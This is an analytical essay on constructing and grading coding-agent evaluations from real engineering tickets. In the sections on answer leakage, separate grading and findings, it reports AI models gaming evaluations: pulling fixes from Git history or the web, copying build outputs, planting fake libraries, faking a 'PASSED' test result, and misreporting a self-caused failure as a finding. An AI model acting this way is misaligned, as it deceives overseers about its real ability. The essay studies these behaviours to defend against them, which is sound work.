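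The four models solved 67–85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but only 1–9% when they had to ask for it. Their questions covered 24–36% of the gaps.

These scores exaggerate how badly agents would do on ordinary tickets. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, and an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it has a one-in-three chance of resolving each of four gaps, it will resolve all four only about 1% of the time. In real work, a wrong guess about one detail might take only a few minutes to correct.

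An agent could also pass by asking about everything, which would waste its colleagues' time. Trinh and colleagues therefore score the questions separately:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of questions that were relevant, and R is the share of gaps that the agent asked about. An agent scores about 15% if it covers 80% of the gaps but asks so many questions that only 8% are relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most software tasks but had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models, 29.9%, because only about a quarter of its questions were relevant.

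A developer can build this kind of test from its own records, since old chat threads show what engineers asked before they started and what their colleagues answered. The developer should report the number of questions alongside the success rate, because an agent that solves half the tickets after two questions each is more useful than one that needs twenty questions each to solve as many.

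## Rebuilding the code, tools and data of the time

Even with a good prompt, an agent needs the old code, tools and data. The engineer who traced the drop in arithmetic scores compared the answers of two versions of a model. An agent can repeat that comparison only if the developer kept both versions, the arithmetic questions and the program that checked the answers. If somebody deleted the older version to free up disk space, the agent can't find the commas the way she did.

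Evaluators build the snapshot around a commit, a saved state of the codebase in the version-control program Git, and try to match everything else to the commit's date.

| Part | What evaluators can freeze | What they have to imitate | What is usually lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The commit just before the change | Nothing | Edits that nobody committed |
| Dependencies (the libraries the code uses) | Exact versions, with a local copy of each | A package server that offers only versions from before that date | Packages that their owners have deleted |
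| Build system | Compilers and build scripts | Remote build machines and shared caches | Expired tools and indexes |
| Model weights and datasets | Full copies | Private user data, with invented records | Weights saved partway through training |
| Hardware | GPU type and driver version, while the machines last | Large clusters, on a few machines | Retired chips and the one faulty machine |
| Scheduler, which assigns jobs to GPUs | Its settings and job history | A small program that accepts the same commands | Competition from other people's jobs |
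| Experiment tracker, which records results | An export of all earlier runs | A read-only version that answers the same queries | Deleted runs and the original text of edited notes |
| Code search | An index of the old code | The search tool, running on that index | The order in which results appeared |

If an old project asks for "version 2 or later" of a library, a rebuild installs today's version, which may lack a function that the old code calls. Evaluators avoid this by pinning each dependency, which means recording its exact version. They must also build the project itself from the old source because, as *FormulaCode* (2026) points out, installing a ready-made package would mean testing the packaged version instead of the code in the pull request.

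Internal services are harder to restore. Jha and colleagues call this the "time travel" problem. Meta's code search covers only recent code, not old commits. Compilers and command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and some indexes that the build system needs expire within days or weeks. Meta instead reverses each change on the current codebase. This gives the agent working tools, but the code around the task is newer than the code the engineer saw.

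The snapshot should also include memory and processor limits. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one model under six sets of limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks for agents. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to about three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes and barely changed the score. Raising them further let the agent use methods that need a lot of memory. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a minimum amount of resources and stopping it only if it exceeds a higher maximum, with the two close enough that scores at either level are about the same.

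### Checking that a restored task works

1. Restore the snapshot and run the hidden tests on the old code. At least one must fail, and the cause must be the problem in the ticket, not a missing library.
2. Apply the reference change and run the tests again. They must all pass.
3. Repeat both steps several times, and drop any task whose results vary.
4. Put two submissions through the complete grading process. The reference change should get full marks, and an agent that does nothing should get none.
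5. Repeat all the checks on a schedule, and whenever the machines, drivers or container software change.

Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, used the before-and-after check to prepare 178 bugs from Google's internal tracker. They removed bugs with unstable tests. They also removed human-reported bugs linked to the company's platform for integration tests, which check that several programs work together, and this probably excluded many of the faults that arise between systems.

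Repeating the tests a few times catches only the least stable tasks. *BeyondSWE* (2026) ran its tests five times, and other projects run theirs three times. If the reference change fails one run in ten for reasons unrelated to the code, the chance of missing this in n runs is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three runs and 59% for five. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Grading the reference change again every time the evaluation runs adds more runs with little extra effort.

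Large test suites make instability worse. The median SWE-bench task has 51 tests of existing behavior. If each fails at random 1% of the time, a correct fix will fail about 40% of the time.

Even a widely used evaluation can have many such faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the container or the grading setup. One fault made the test program launch as many as 128 parallel workers on small files and crash. Another left old compiled files in place, so the grader tested the original code instead of the agent's. In the final set of 642 tasks, the reference change passes every task and an empty patch fails them all.

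Evaluators should also report tasks that wouldn't run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score 67% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

### Building environments automatically

Reconstructing an old environment by hand can take hours, so researchers have handed much of the job to agents. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to do this for 21,692 public repositories. For each one, the agent looked through the files, tried to install the project, read the error messages and revised its installation script. The researchers then used that script for every task from the repository.

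About one in five repositories worked with a single attempt each. Of 583,809 candidate tasks, 41,349 (7%) had a test that went from failing to passing. Removing tasks with unclear descriptions left 33,049, and three repeated runs eliminated another 970, for a final set of 32,079.

The agent's work was cheap, at about 9 cents per repository or $1,900 in total, but building and testing the environments took about 26,400 machine-hours, or roughly 50 minutes for each task in the final set. The finished images take up 26 tebibytes, about 0.9 GB per task. Sharing libraries between tasks, as InfraDev does, would reduce the total storage.

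More attempts help a lot. Badertdinov and colleagues also tested several agents on 103 tasks for which people had already written working instructions. The best agent set up 27.1% of the tasks on the first try and 62.7% within ten tries. A fixed sequence of steps that couldn't explore the code set up 12.1% and 15.7%. The researchers could check each attempt against the human instructions, but for a new task, evaluators have to rely on the before-and-after check.

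Newer builders have higher reported success rates, but these are partly based on easier standards. In *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026), the best system built images for 180 of 200 repositories, and Claude Code built 171. Those figures count every image that built, even if the project's tests don't run in it. *EnvAgent* (2026) produced working environments for 66.7–90.7% of 54 scientific repositories, depending on the model, compared with 37.0–51.9% for two other methods.

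Two measures reduce build failures. *FormulaCode* reuses the build script from the nearest commit that built successfully, since requirements rarely change much between neighboring commits. *daVinci-Env* (2026) copies code from a local store, so a build doesn't fail when GitHub is slow or unavailable.

A developer's staff could solve some of the common problems, such as missing passwords for private package servers, once for the whole codebase. But Badertdinov and colleagues could use only projects that fit in a single container, which excludes systems made up of several services, databases or job queues. Much of a frontier developer's infrastructure consists of such systems, so its success rate could be lower than theirs.

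### How the answer leaks through the environment

Restoring an old commit in Git changes the visible files, but later commits may remain in a hidden folder. One of them is the reference change, which an agent can read with a single command. In 2025, a report on SWE-bench's public issue tracker showed that the benchmark's containers had this fault. The SWE-bench team had tried to remove later commits, but its code had missed some. Dan and colleagues note that the same problem later appeared in SWE-Bench Pro.

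According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the team fixed the fault by removing later history from its images, and did further cleanup in early 2026. The fix didn't change copies people had already downloaded, including those at Cursor, where Jain did the study.

Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. In 57% of attempts, the model found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it searched the Git history. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the answer. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose answers it had retrieved, so the model often looked up answers it could have worked out.

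Cursor replaces the whole history with a single commit. This prevents the leak but also removes information that engineers use, such as when and why someone last changed a line. For work where that information matters, evaluators can keep the earlier commits and delete only the later ones, along with any branches and tags (labels that often mark releases) that lead to them. Earlier tags should stay. *One to More, More to One* (2026) keeps them because some projects get their version number from a tag and won't build without it.

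The finished code can also remain elsewhere on the machine. In the tasks used for *Maco-RL* (2026), models copied missing functions from a build output folder and a second copy of the source code. The researchers deleted both kinds of copy, along with installed versions of the project. A tool that is too new can also give a hint. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the container had a version in which the bug was already fixed. The agent concluded that a fix existed and went looking for it.

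Documentation written later can reveal the answer, just as later chat messages can. Filtering pages by creation date isn't enough, because an engineer who finds the cause of a crash may add it to an incident report that a colleague opened days earlier.

An open network makes the code, tools and data harder to control. While preparing the new version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. They now let the agent's container connect only to the server that runs the model. Blocking the network can't remove answers the model learned in training.

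Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents internet access because they work best with all their tools. It tells them not to look for solutions and calls this "surprisingly effective", but Terminal-Bench 4.0 still had to remove two tasks with public solutions. If a task comes from confidential work, its solution probably isn't on the public web but is almost certainly on the developer's internal network. It is therefore safer to give agents a copy of the internal tools limited to what existed when the work began than to tell them not to look.

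### Grading in a separate container

Evaluators should add the hidden tests only after the agent has stopped, so that it can't read or edit them. But if the tests run in the agent's own container, changes it made earlier can still affect the result. Dan and colleagues showed this with a scripted agent that fixed nothing but received full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

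Models also got credit for work that wouldn't have run anywhere else. When some of them couldn't download a library, they created a fake version of it outside the project's code. The tests passed in that container, but the code change wouldn't have worked for a colleague who received it alone.

The remedy is to save the agent's changes as a patch, apply them to a fresh copy of the snapshot and run the tests there. Terminal-Bench has used separate containers since version 3.0 (previously called Frontier-Bench), copying over only the files that make up the result, such as a patch, a trained model or a copy of a database.

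Separate grading also saves compute when evaluators repair a task. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* requires them to rerun the agent if they change its environment, but lets them regrade the saved files if they change only the tests. This matters when a single attempt occupies eight GPUs for hours.

Harbor (2026), the software that runs Terminal-Bench, can't transfer running processes to a separate grading container. If the task is to revive a crashed service, the agent has to leave files from which the grader can start it. Fake libraries inside the patch still reach the grader, so Dan and colleagues check patches for those separately.

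### Work that needed thousands of GPUs

Suppose a training run on 4,096 GPUs keeps stopping, and an engineer traces the problem to how the program recovers when a GPU fails. Evaluators who turn this work into a task will not rent 4,096 GPUs for every attempt at it.

One option is to rerun the work on a smaller scale, with a smaller model on eight GPUs. The agent can then change the code and see what happens, but some problems disappear. If each GPU fails once every five years on average, a run on 4,096 of them will have a failure about every 11 hours, while a run on eight will have one about every seven and a half months. Evaluators can cause a failure on purpose, but they have to know which one to cause. The agent also no longer has to find it among thousands of machines. Deng and colleagues suggest imitating many GPUs on a few GPUs or on ordinary processors. This could show whether data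 reaches the right place, but not how fast the real run would be.

Evaluators can also give the agent the recorded logs and ask for the cause, as in OpenAI-Proof Q&A. This keeps the original scale and confusion, but it tests only how well the agent reads evidence, not how well it chooses what to measure next. Evaluators can restore a little of that choice by releasing each log only when the agent asks for it.

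The option that takes the least work to build is a set of questions about the recorded failure, such as "Which machine failed first?" and "Why didn't the run recover?" Short answers are easy to grade, but the agent can learn from each question where to look. In this example, it can learn from the second question that the fault lies in the recovery, which the engineer spent most of her time finding out. A correct answer also doesn't show that the agent could write the repair.

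All three options need records that developers often throw away. Jha and colleagues report that Meta keeps test logs and records of failures only briefly. A developer that wants to use large failures as tasks therefore has to save the logs, settings and relevant weights when it closes the ticket, before anyone knows whether the failure will make a good test.

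## Grading against the change that engineers merged

When the agent stops, evaluators have its change, the engineer's merged change and the tests that came with the merged change. The merged change is only one good answer, so grading the agent's change by how closely it matches could penalize other good answers. To fix the training job that ran out of memory, the engineer kept the list of errors and stored each one as a bare number. An agent could instead write the numbers to a file and draw the plots from there. The two versions would share almost no lines, but the team might accept either.

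The merged change also doesn't show which of its details matter. In one task from METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent had to write a JavaScript function that runs a piece of code on every element of an array. The engineer's function returned nothing and included empty elements, while the agent's function returned the array and skipped empty elements. The request didn't settle either point, the tests covered neither, and METR's reviewer couldn't say which behavior was right. A grader that looked for differences from the merged change would have counted both as errors.

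### Four ways to grade a change

Graders make two kinds of mistake. A false pass is a change that the grader accepts but the codebase's maintainers would reject, and a false failure is the reverse.

| Grader | Cost | Typical false passes | Typical false failures | How to check it against maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | Computing time only | Untested behavior, code that nobody wants to maintain | Valid solutions with other names or wording | Maintainers review some passes and some failures |
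| Strengthened tests | Hours or days of work per task, then computing time | Code that nobody wants to maintain | Valid designs that the new tests didn't anticipate | The same, plus several correct solutions that must pass |
| Model with a rubric, comparing the two changes | Writing the rubric, then a small fee per attempt | Neat code with a hidden bug, work by the same model | Unusual designs | The same, separately for each model it grades |
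| Engineers reviewing blind | Up to an hour or so per attempt | Bugs that appear only when the code runs | Matters of taste | A second engineer reviews the same changes |

The original tests cause false failures because engineers write them, as OpenAI points out, to check one specific change, not to define what every solution must do. Strengthened tests mainly reduce false passes. For example, InfraDev's hidden probes rejected about a third of the submissions that had passed the official tests. But each new test can reject a good solution. In Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode, each task's author guards against both mistakes by trying to get a deliberately wrong or lazy solution past the grader, then writing a valid solution that differs from the reference and checking that it passes.

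This takes a lot of work. Each of FrontierCode's 150 tasks took more than 40 hours to prepare, for a total of at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Blind review needs less preparation but takes more time for every attempt. When experts graded GDPval, OpenAI's test of general office work, each question took about an hour, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. At that rate, 40 hours is enough for 40 reviews of one task, which would cover eight models with five attempts each. A developer can therefore save time by using reviewers if it tests two or three models once, but tests and a rubric are the better choice if it repeats the evaluation for every new model.

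### METR's 2025 study of changes that passed the tests

In the August 2025 study, METR compared grading by the engineers' original tests with human review. The 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, and each had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic harness, passed all of these tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one randomly chosen attempt on each of 15 tasks and found none that could be merged without changes.

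They found these problems, often several in the same change:

| Problem | In the 4 changes that passed the tests | In the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few new tests | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 | 7 |

The contrast between 38% and zero is weaker than it looks because only four of the reviewed changes had passed the tests. Reviewers rejected all four, but the true share of test-passing changes that could be merged might still be as high as 60%. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards for tests and documentation.

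The changes that passed were still useful. METR roughly estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to make one mergeable, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks. In one case, the agent's function for splitting text behaved exactly like the engineer's, but it was longer, repeated a calculation that the library already had a function for, and lacked adequate tests. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

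### Maintainers review solutions to SWE-bench tasks

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them who had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though every one of them had been good enough to merge the first time. Reviewers differ, and these ones also had to work without the projects' usual automatic checks. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score:

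adjusted score = share of the model's changes accepted / 0.68

A model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points higher from the automatic tests than from the maintainers. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points.

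The adjustment is uncertain. The 68% is based on 47 human changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR doesn't include in its results. The adjusted score of 50% could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

Estimates of how long a task an agent can handle depend heavily on whether automatic tests or maintainers judge the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when graded by the tests, compared with about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that the tests give much too high a figure, but neither number is precise because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length.

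False failures seemed rare. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks, and they found a valid solution for only one task. However, METR didn't choose these changes at random, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many faulty tests among the tasks that its o3 model often failed.

The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the human changes had already been through review and their authors could revise them, while each agent submitted one attempt and got no comments. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write mergeable code. A developer could give the agent one round of review comments and report the results with and without it, along with the reviewers' time. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models.

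### How to measure a grader's errors

A developer can repeat METR's comparison with its own grader. It needs maintainers' blind decisions on a random sample of changes, including some that the grader rejected, since false failures would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose the results for 100 changes are as follows:

| | Maintainers accept | Maintainers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 36 | 24 |
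| Grader fails | 4 | 36 |

The grader and the maintainers agree on 72 changes. Some of that agreement is luck, because a grader that passed 60 changes at random would agree with them on about 48. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.46

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

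The table also gives the two error rates. The grader passes 24 of the 60 changes that maintainers reject, so its false pass rate f is 40%. It fails 4 of the 40 that they accept, so its false failure rate m is 10%. If it passes a share s of a model's changes, the share that maintainers would accept is

(s − f) / (1 − f − m)

For a model with a pass rate of 70%, that is (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 60%.

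This correction works only if the grader makes the same mistakes on every model, and METR's results suggest it won't. GPT-5's changes had substantially more code-quality problems than the Anthropic models' changes, and tests can't detect such problems. A developer should therefore have maintainers review a new sample for each new model.

Maintainers' decisions aren't a perfect standard either. The newsletter Justified Posteriors reports that in GDPval, human experts agreed on which of two pieces of work was better only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Before a developer treats a grader's disagreement with one maintainer as the grader's error, it should find out how often a second maintainer disagrees with the first.

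### FrontierCode scores mergeability

Cognition, which published FrontierCode in June 2026, sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own coding models. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from 36 projects that they maintain. They also wrote the grading criteria, which fall into two groups. Blockers are faults for which a maintainer would refuse the change, such as a wrong result or edits to unrelated files. Non-blockers are matters like readability, which lower the score but don't prevent a merge. In formula form,

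score = B × (weights of the criteria met / weights of all criteria)

where B is 1 if the change clears every blocker and 0 if it doesn't.

Cognition uses several methods to check the criteria. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and a program checks that the agent edited only the files it needed to. A language model judges qualities such as readability. Two further methods deal with problems that ordinary tests handle badly:

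- To check the tests that the agent wrote, Cognition runs them on the old code, where they must fail. This is a good check for bug fixes. For a new feature it shows little, because any test that calls a missing function will fail.
- To avoid rejecting a solution over a name, a language model adapts the reference tests to the agent's code. The danger is that the model will adapt a test so far that it accepts a mistake. Evaluators who copy this method should at least run the adapted tests on a few solutions they know to be wrong.

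One of Cognition's examples shows how strict the blockers can be. The agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the new function sends warnings, the first line would go there without the rest. Cognition counts this as a blocker, so the change scores zero. The reasoning is sound, but another maintainer might have merged the change and asked for a correction later. A benchmark with many criteria like this partly measures how well a model guesses one maintainer's preferences.

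In the first results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100, which implies about 87% on the easiest 50. The overall score therefore depends heavily on which tasks are included.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It also adds criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out later. A model's score can differ from the share of its changes that were mergeable. If Claude Opus 5.5's mergeable changes earned 90% of the points on average, about 51% of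 its changes cleared every blocker.

Cognition has a stake in the results, but this doesn't seem to have helped its own model, SWE-2. It came third of the eight models listed for version 1.1 but only sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%. The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the criteria, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's catalog entry, *FrontierCode 1.1*, labels that version "Not enough info". Cognition also says that FrontierCode reduces grading errors by 81%, but describes the reduction once as fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro and once as fewer false passes and false failures than other leading benchmarks.

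### Models prefer their own work

When Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, people grade the results by hand. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In the November round, no model reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one, the analysis of a data center. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the employee standard on average and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two score about the same on the index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

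An average score can be high even when none of the work is ready to use. In October, when the best average was also 65%, Hong and colleagues wrote that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those results if a person had submitted it. FrontierCode's blockers give such work a zero, so readers won't mistake a high score for usable work.

The November test also matters for replacing the human graders with models, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model grader would face the same choice when comparing an agent's change with the one engineers merged. Using more capable models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

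Suppose two models each produce mergeable changes 40% of the time, and one of them grades both. It passes 90% of the mergeable changes from each model, but it also wrongly passes 25% of the other model's bad changes and 50% of its own. The other model's pass rate will be 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 51%, and the grader's own will be 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50, or 66%. A developer that has its newest model grade itself could mistake that 15-point difference for progress.

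A grader from another company should help, but it might still rate AI-written code above a person's because of its style. Evaluators can test for this by mixing the merged changes, unlabeled, into the submissions. If engineers accept 80% of the merged changes and 50% of the agent's, while the model grader accepts 60% of both, the grader is biased toward the agent. Asking a model narrow questions with answers in the code, such as whether the change repeats an existing function, is safer than asking which change is better.

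### A rubric for the memory fix

For example, the rubric for the training job that ran out of memory has 100 points, and a change that fails any blocker scores zero.

| Criterion | How to check it | Points | Blocker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory use stays level over ten validation passes | Hidden test | 20 | Yes |
| The error plots show the same values as before | Compare the plotted numbers from the old and new code | 10 | Yes |
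| Training continues normally after validation | Compare the model after one more training step | 10 | Yes |
| Existing tests still pass | Run them | 10 | Yes |
| Batch size and validation schedule are unchanged | Compare the settings | 10 | Yes |
| The team could maintain the code | Two engineers review it blind | 10 | Yes |
| A new test fails on the old code and passes on the new | Run it on both | 15 | No |
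| Names are clear and no code is repeated | Model grader, with engineers checking a sample | 10 | No |
| The description explains the cause | Model grader, with engineers checking a sample | 5 | No |

The third criterion is there because a careless fix could permanently stop the program from keeping intermediate results, and the model can't learn without them. The fifth follows from the ticket, whose author had already found that smaller batches worked but were slow.

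Before using the rubric, evaluators should try it on changes whose quality they already know. Cognition requires each author to write four solutions that should earn different scores between 0 and 100%. For the memory fix, the trial might look like this:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| The merged change | 100 |
| The engineer's first draft, with the unclear variable name | 90 |
| Errors written to a file, but no new test | 85 |
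| Plotting list deleted | 0 |
| Smaller batches | 0 |
| Eighty tangled lines that work | 0 |

The third row matters most for catching false failures. If the plotting check looked inside the engineer's list, it would reject this version because the list no longer exists, so the check has to compare the plotted numbers instead. The last row depends on the two engineers' judgment, so evaluators need a third engineer to decide when those two disagree.

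### When the merged change was wrong

Merged changes sometimes contain mistakes. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the merged change, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition doesn't report how many of these differences correct real faults, but its checks often found unusual cases that the merged changes handled badly. In one project, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

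Evaluators can find many such faults by searching the codebase's later history for fixes to the same lines. They should then use the fixed version as the reference and add a test for the fault, provided that a careful engineer could have foreseen it at the time. If they find a fault only after grading some models, they have to regrade the saved submissions.

If the team later reverted the whole change, its value as a reference depends on why they reverted it. Suppose an engineer makes a data loader faster, but the team reverts the change because some training examples now appear twice. A fair task can use the second, successful attempt as its reference and test that every example appears once. If the team reverted the change because management canceled the project, the code may still be a good reference.

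Jobs that ended in a reverted change are probably harder than average, because experienced engineers got them wrong. Discarding them all is the easiest policy, but it would raise the score. Changes that the team reverted because of a bug are also useful for testing a grader. Each contains a mistake that a human reviewer missed, and a good grader should reject the change.

### When the agent's answer is better

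The agent may also find a simpler fix than the engineer did, or handle a case the engineer forgot. A grader that treats the merged change as the ideal will mark these improvements as errors.

With human reviewers, the solution is to show both changes in random order, without names, and ask whether they would merge each one and which they prefer. The merge question has to apply to each change separately, because a change can be worse than the engineer's and still be good enough to merge. The first question shows how much of the work the agent can do, and the second shows whether it does the work better than the staff. Reviewers may recognize a change that their own team merged, a weakness METR acknowledges in its study, so a maintainer who joined the team later is a better choice.

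When a submission fails a test but a reviewer thinks it is right, evaluators should work out which behavior the prompt required. If the prompt allowed both the submission's behavior and the behavior the test checks for, they should change the test to accept either and regrade every model, because other models may have lost points for the same reason.

### When the result is a finding

Some work items end in an explanation instead of a code change, and a convincing explanation can be wrong. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs couldn't return one. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader that read only the conclusion might have accepted it, so graders also need the settings and the raw results.

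An explanation is easier to grade if it predicts something. When the arithmetic score fell, the engineer concluded that the answer checker was rejecting numbers with commas. If that was the whole cause, making the checker ignore commas should bring the score from 48% back to about 61%. Evaluators can make that change and measure the score. If it only reaches 55%, there is a second cause that the agent, and perhaps the engineer, missed.

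When the finding is a better method, evaluators can measure the improvement directly, as Owen and Bye did with InnovationEval. When a finding has no natural measurement, evaluators need several experts to judge it blind. If three experts each judge correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be correct about 90% of the time.

If a researcher correctly concluded that an idea didn't help, an agent could reach the same conclusion by running the experiment so badly that no idea would have shown an improvement. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the agent's experiment with a method that they know works. If that method shows no improvement either, the agent's conclusion was right only by luck.

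## Weighting tasks by engineer time or economic value

The share of tasks an agent solves is a poor guide to how much work it can do if some tasks took engineers an hour and others took a week. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gives the example of a developer who uses Claude to write ten pull requests in a day, of which nine are minor documentation updates and one is a critical infrastructure change. An agent that could write only the documentation updates would score 90% despite failing the infrastructure change.

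Evaluators can correct for this by giving each task a weight:

weighted score = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ

As before, yᵢ is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. The weight wᵢ could be the hours an engineer needed for the task. If tasks had different chances of selection, evaluators also divide each task's weight by its chance of selection.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 items of three lengths:

| Length of item | Items | Solved | Total hours | Hours in solved items |
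|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 54 (90%) | 60 | 54 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 15 (50%) | 120 | 60 |
| 40 hours | 10 | 1 (10%) | 400 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 580 | 154 (27%) |

Both percentages are correct. The agent can finish 70% of the tickets, but those tickets account for only 27% of the engineers' time.

### Why the error bars get wider

The ten longest items hold 69% of the weight, so the weighted score depends mostly on them. Solving one more of them would have raised the agent's score to 33%, and solving none would have lowered it to 20%. Either could easily have happened by chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 10% on such items will solve none of the ten about 35% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time.

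A formula from survey statistics, the effective sample size, shows how much information the weighting costs:

effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

In the example, that is 580² / (60 × 1² + 30 × 4² + 10 × 40²), or about 20. The 100 tasks therefore give roughly as much information as 20 tasks of equal weight. The margin of error is about 19 percentage points for the weighted score, compared with 9 for the plain score. If the evaluators fix the number of tasks of each length in advance, the margins fall to about 13 and 7 points.

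Similar tasks widen the true margins of error, because an agent that fails one task in an unfamiliar library will probably fail the others too. To account for this, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculate error bars by repeatedly resampling families of similar tasks, then the tasks within each family, then the runs of each task.

The remedy, as with any rare group, is to sample more long tasks. If the evaluators had chosen 30 one-hour, 30 four-hour and 40 forty-hour tasks, and still weighted each group by its share of the total hours, the margin would have been 7 or 8 points instead of 13. But long tasks also cost the most to prepare and run.

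### Where the hours come from

Errors in time estimates distort the weighted score only when they differ between short and long tasks, because an error that scales every estimate by the same factor cancels out. Suppose somebody guesses 2 hours for the 1-hour tasks and 20 hours for the 40-hour tasks, but gets the 4-hour tasks right. The weighted score rises from 27% to 43%.

| Source | What it measures | Main weakness |
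|---|---|---|
| Time logs | Hours that engineers recorded for the job | Often cover a whole project or day, not one ticket |
| Ticket timestamps | Time from opening to closing | Include nights, waiting and other jobs |
| Recollection | Hours the engineer remembers | Memory is unreliable |
| Model estimates | A guess based on the ticket or the finished work | Too high for short tasks, too low for long ones |
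| Fresh baseline runs | Time that a new person needs | Expensive, and newcomers lack background knowledge |

Timestamps are the easiest measure of engineer time to collect and probably the worst. If the ticket for the crashing training job was open from 9 a.m. on Monday to 6 p.m. on Wednesday, its timestamps would give 57 hours for an afternoon's work. Activity records are better. In an analysis of its staff's sessions with a coding agent, METR (2026) counted each ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message, and counted overlapping sessions only once. A developer could do the same with edits and commands, although this would miss time spent thinking away from the keyboard.

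Engineers can be wrong even about whether they got faster or slower. Dubach (2026) describes a randomized study in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed they had been 20% faster.

Anthropic compared estimates from developers and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the tracked time for 1,000 tickets from open-source projects. The developers' initial estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the tracked times on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. Claude, which saw only each ticket's title and description, reached 0.46. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, the kind of error that raised the score to 43% in the case described above. Showing it ten tickets with their true times barely helped.

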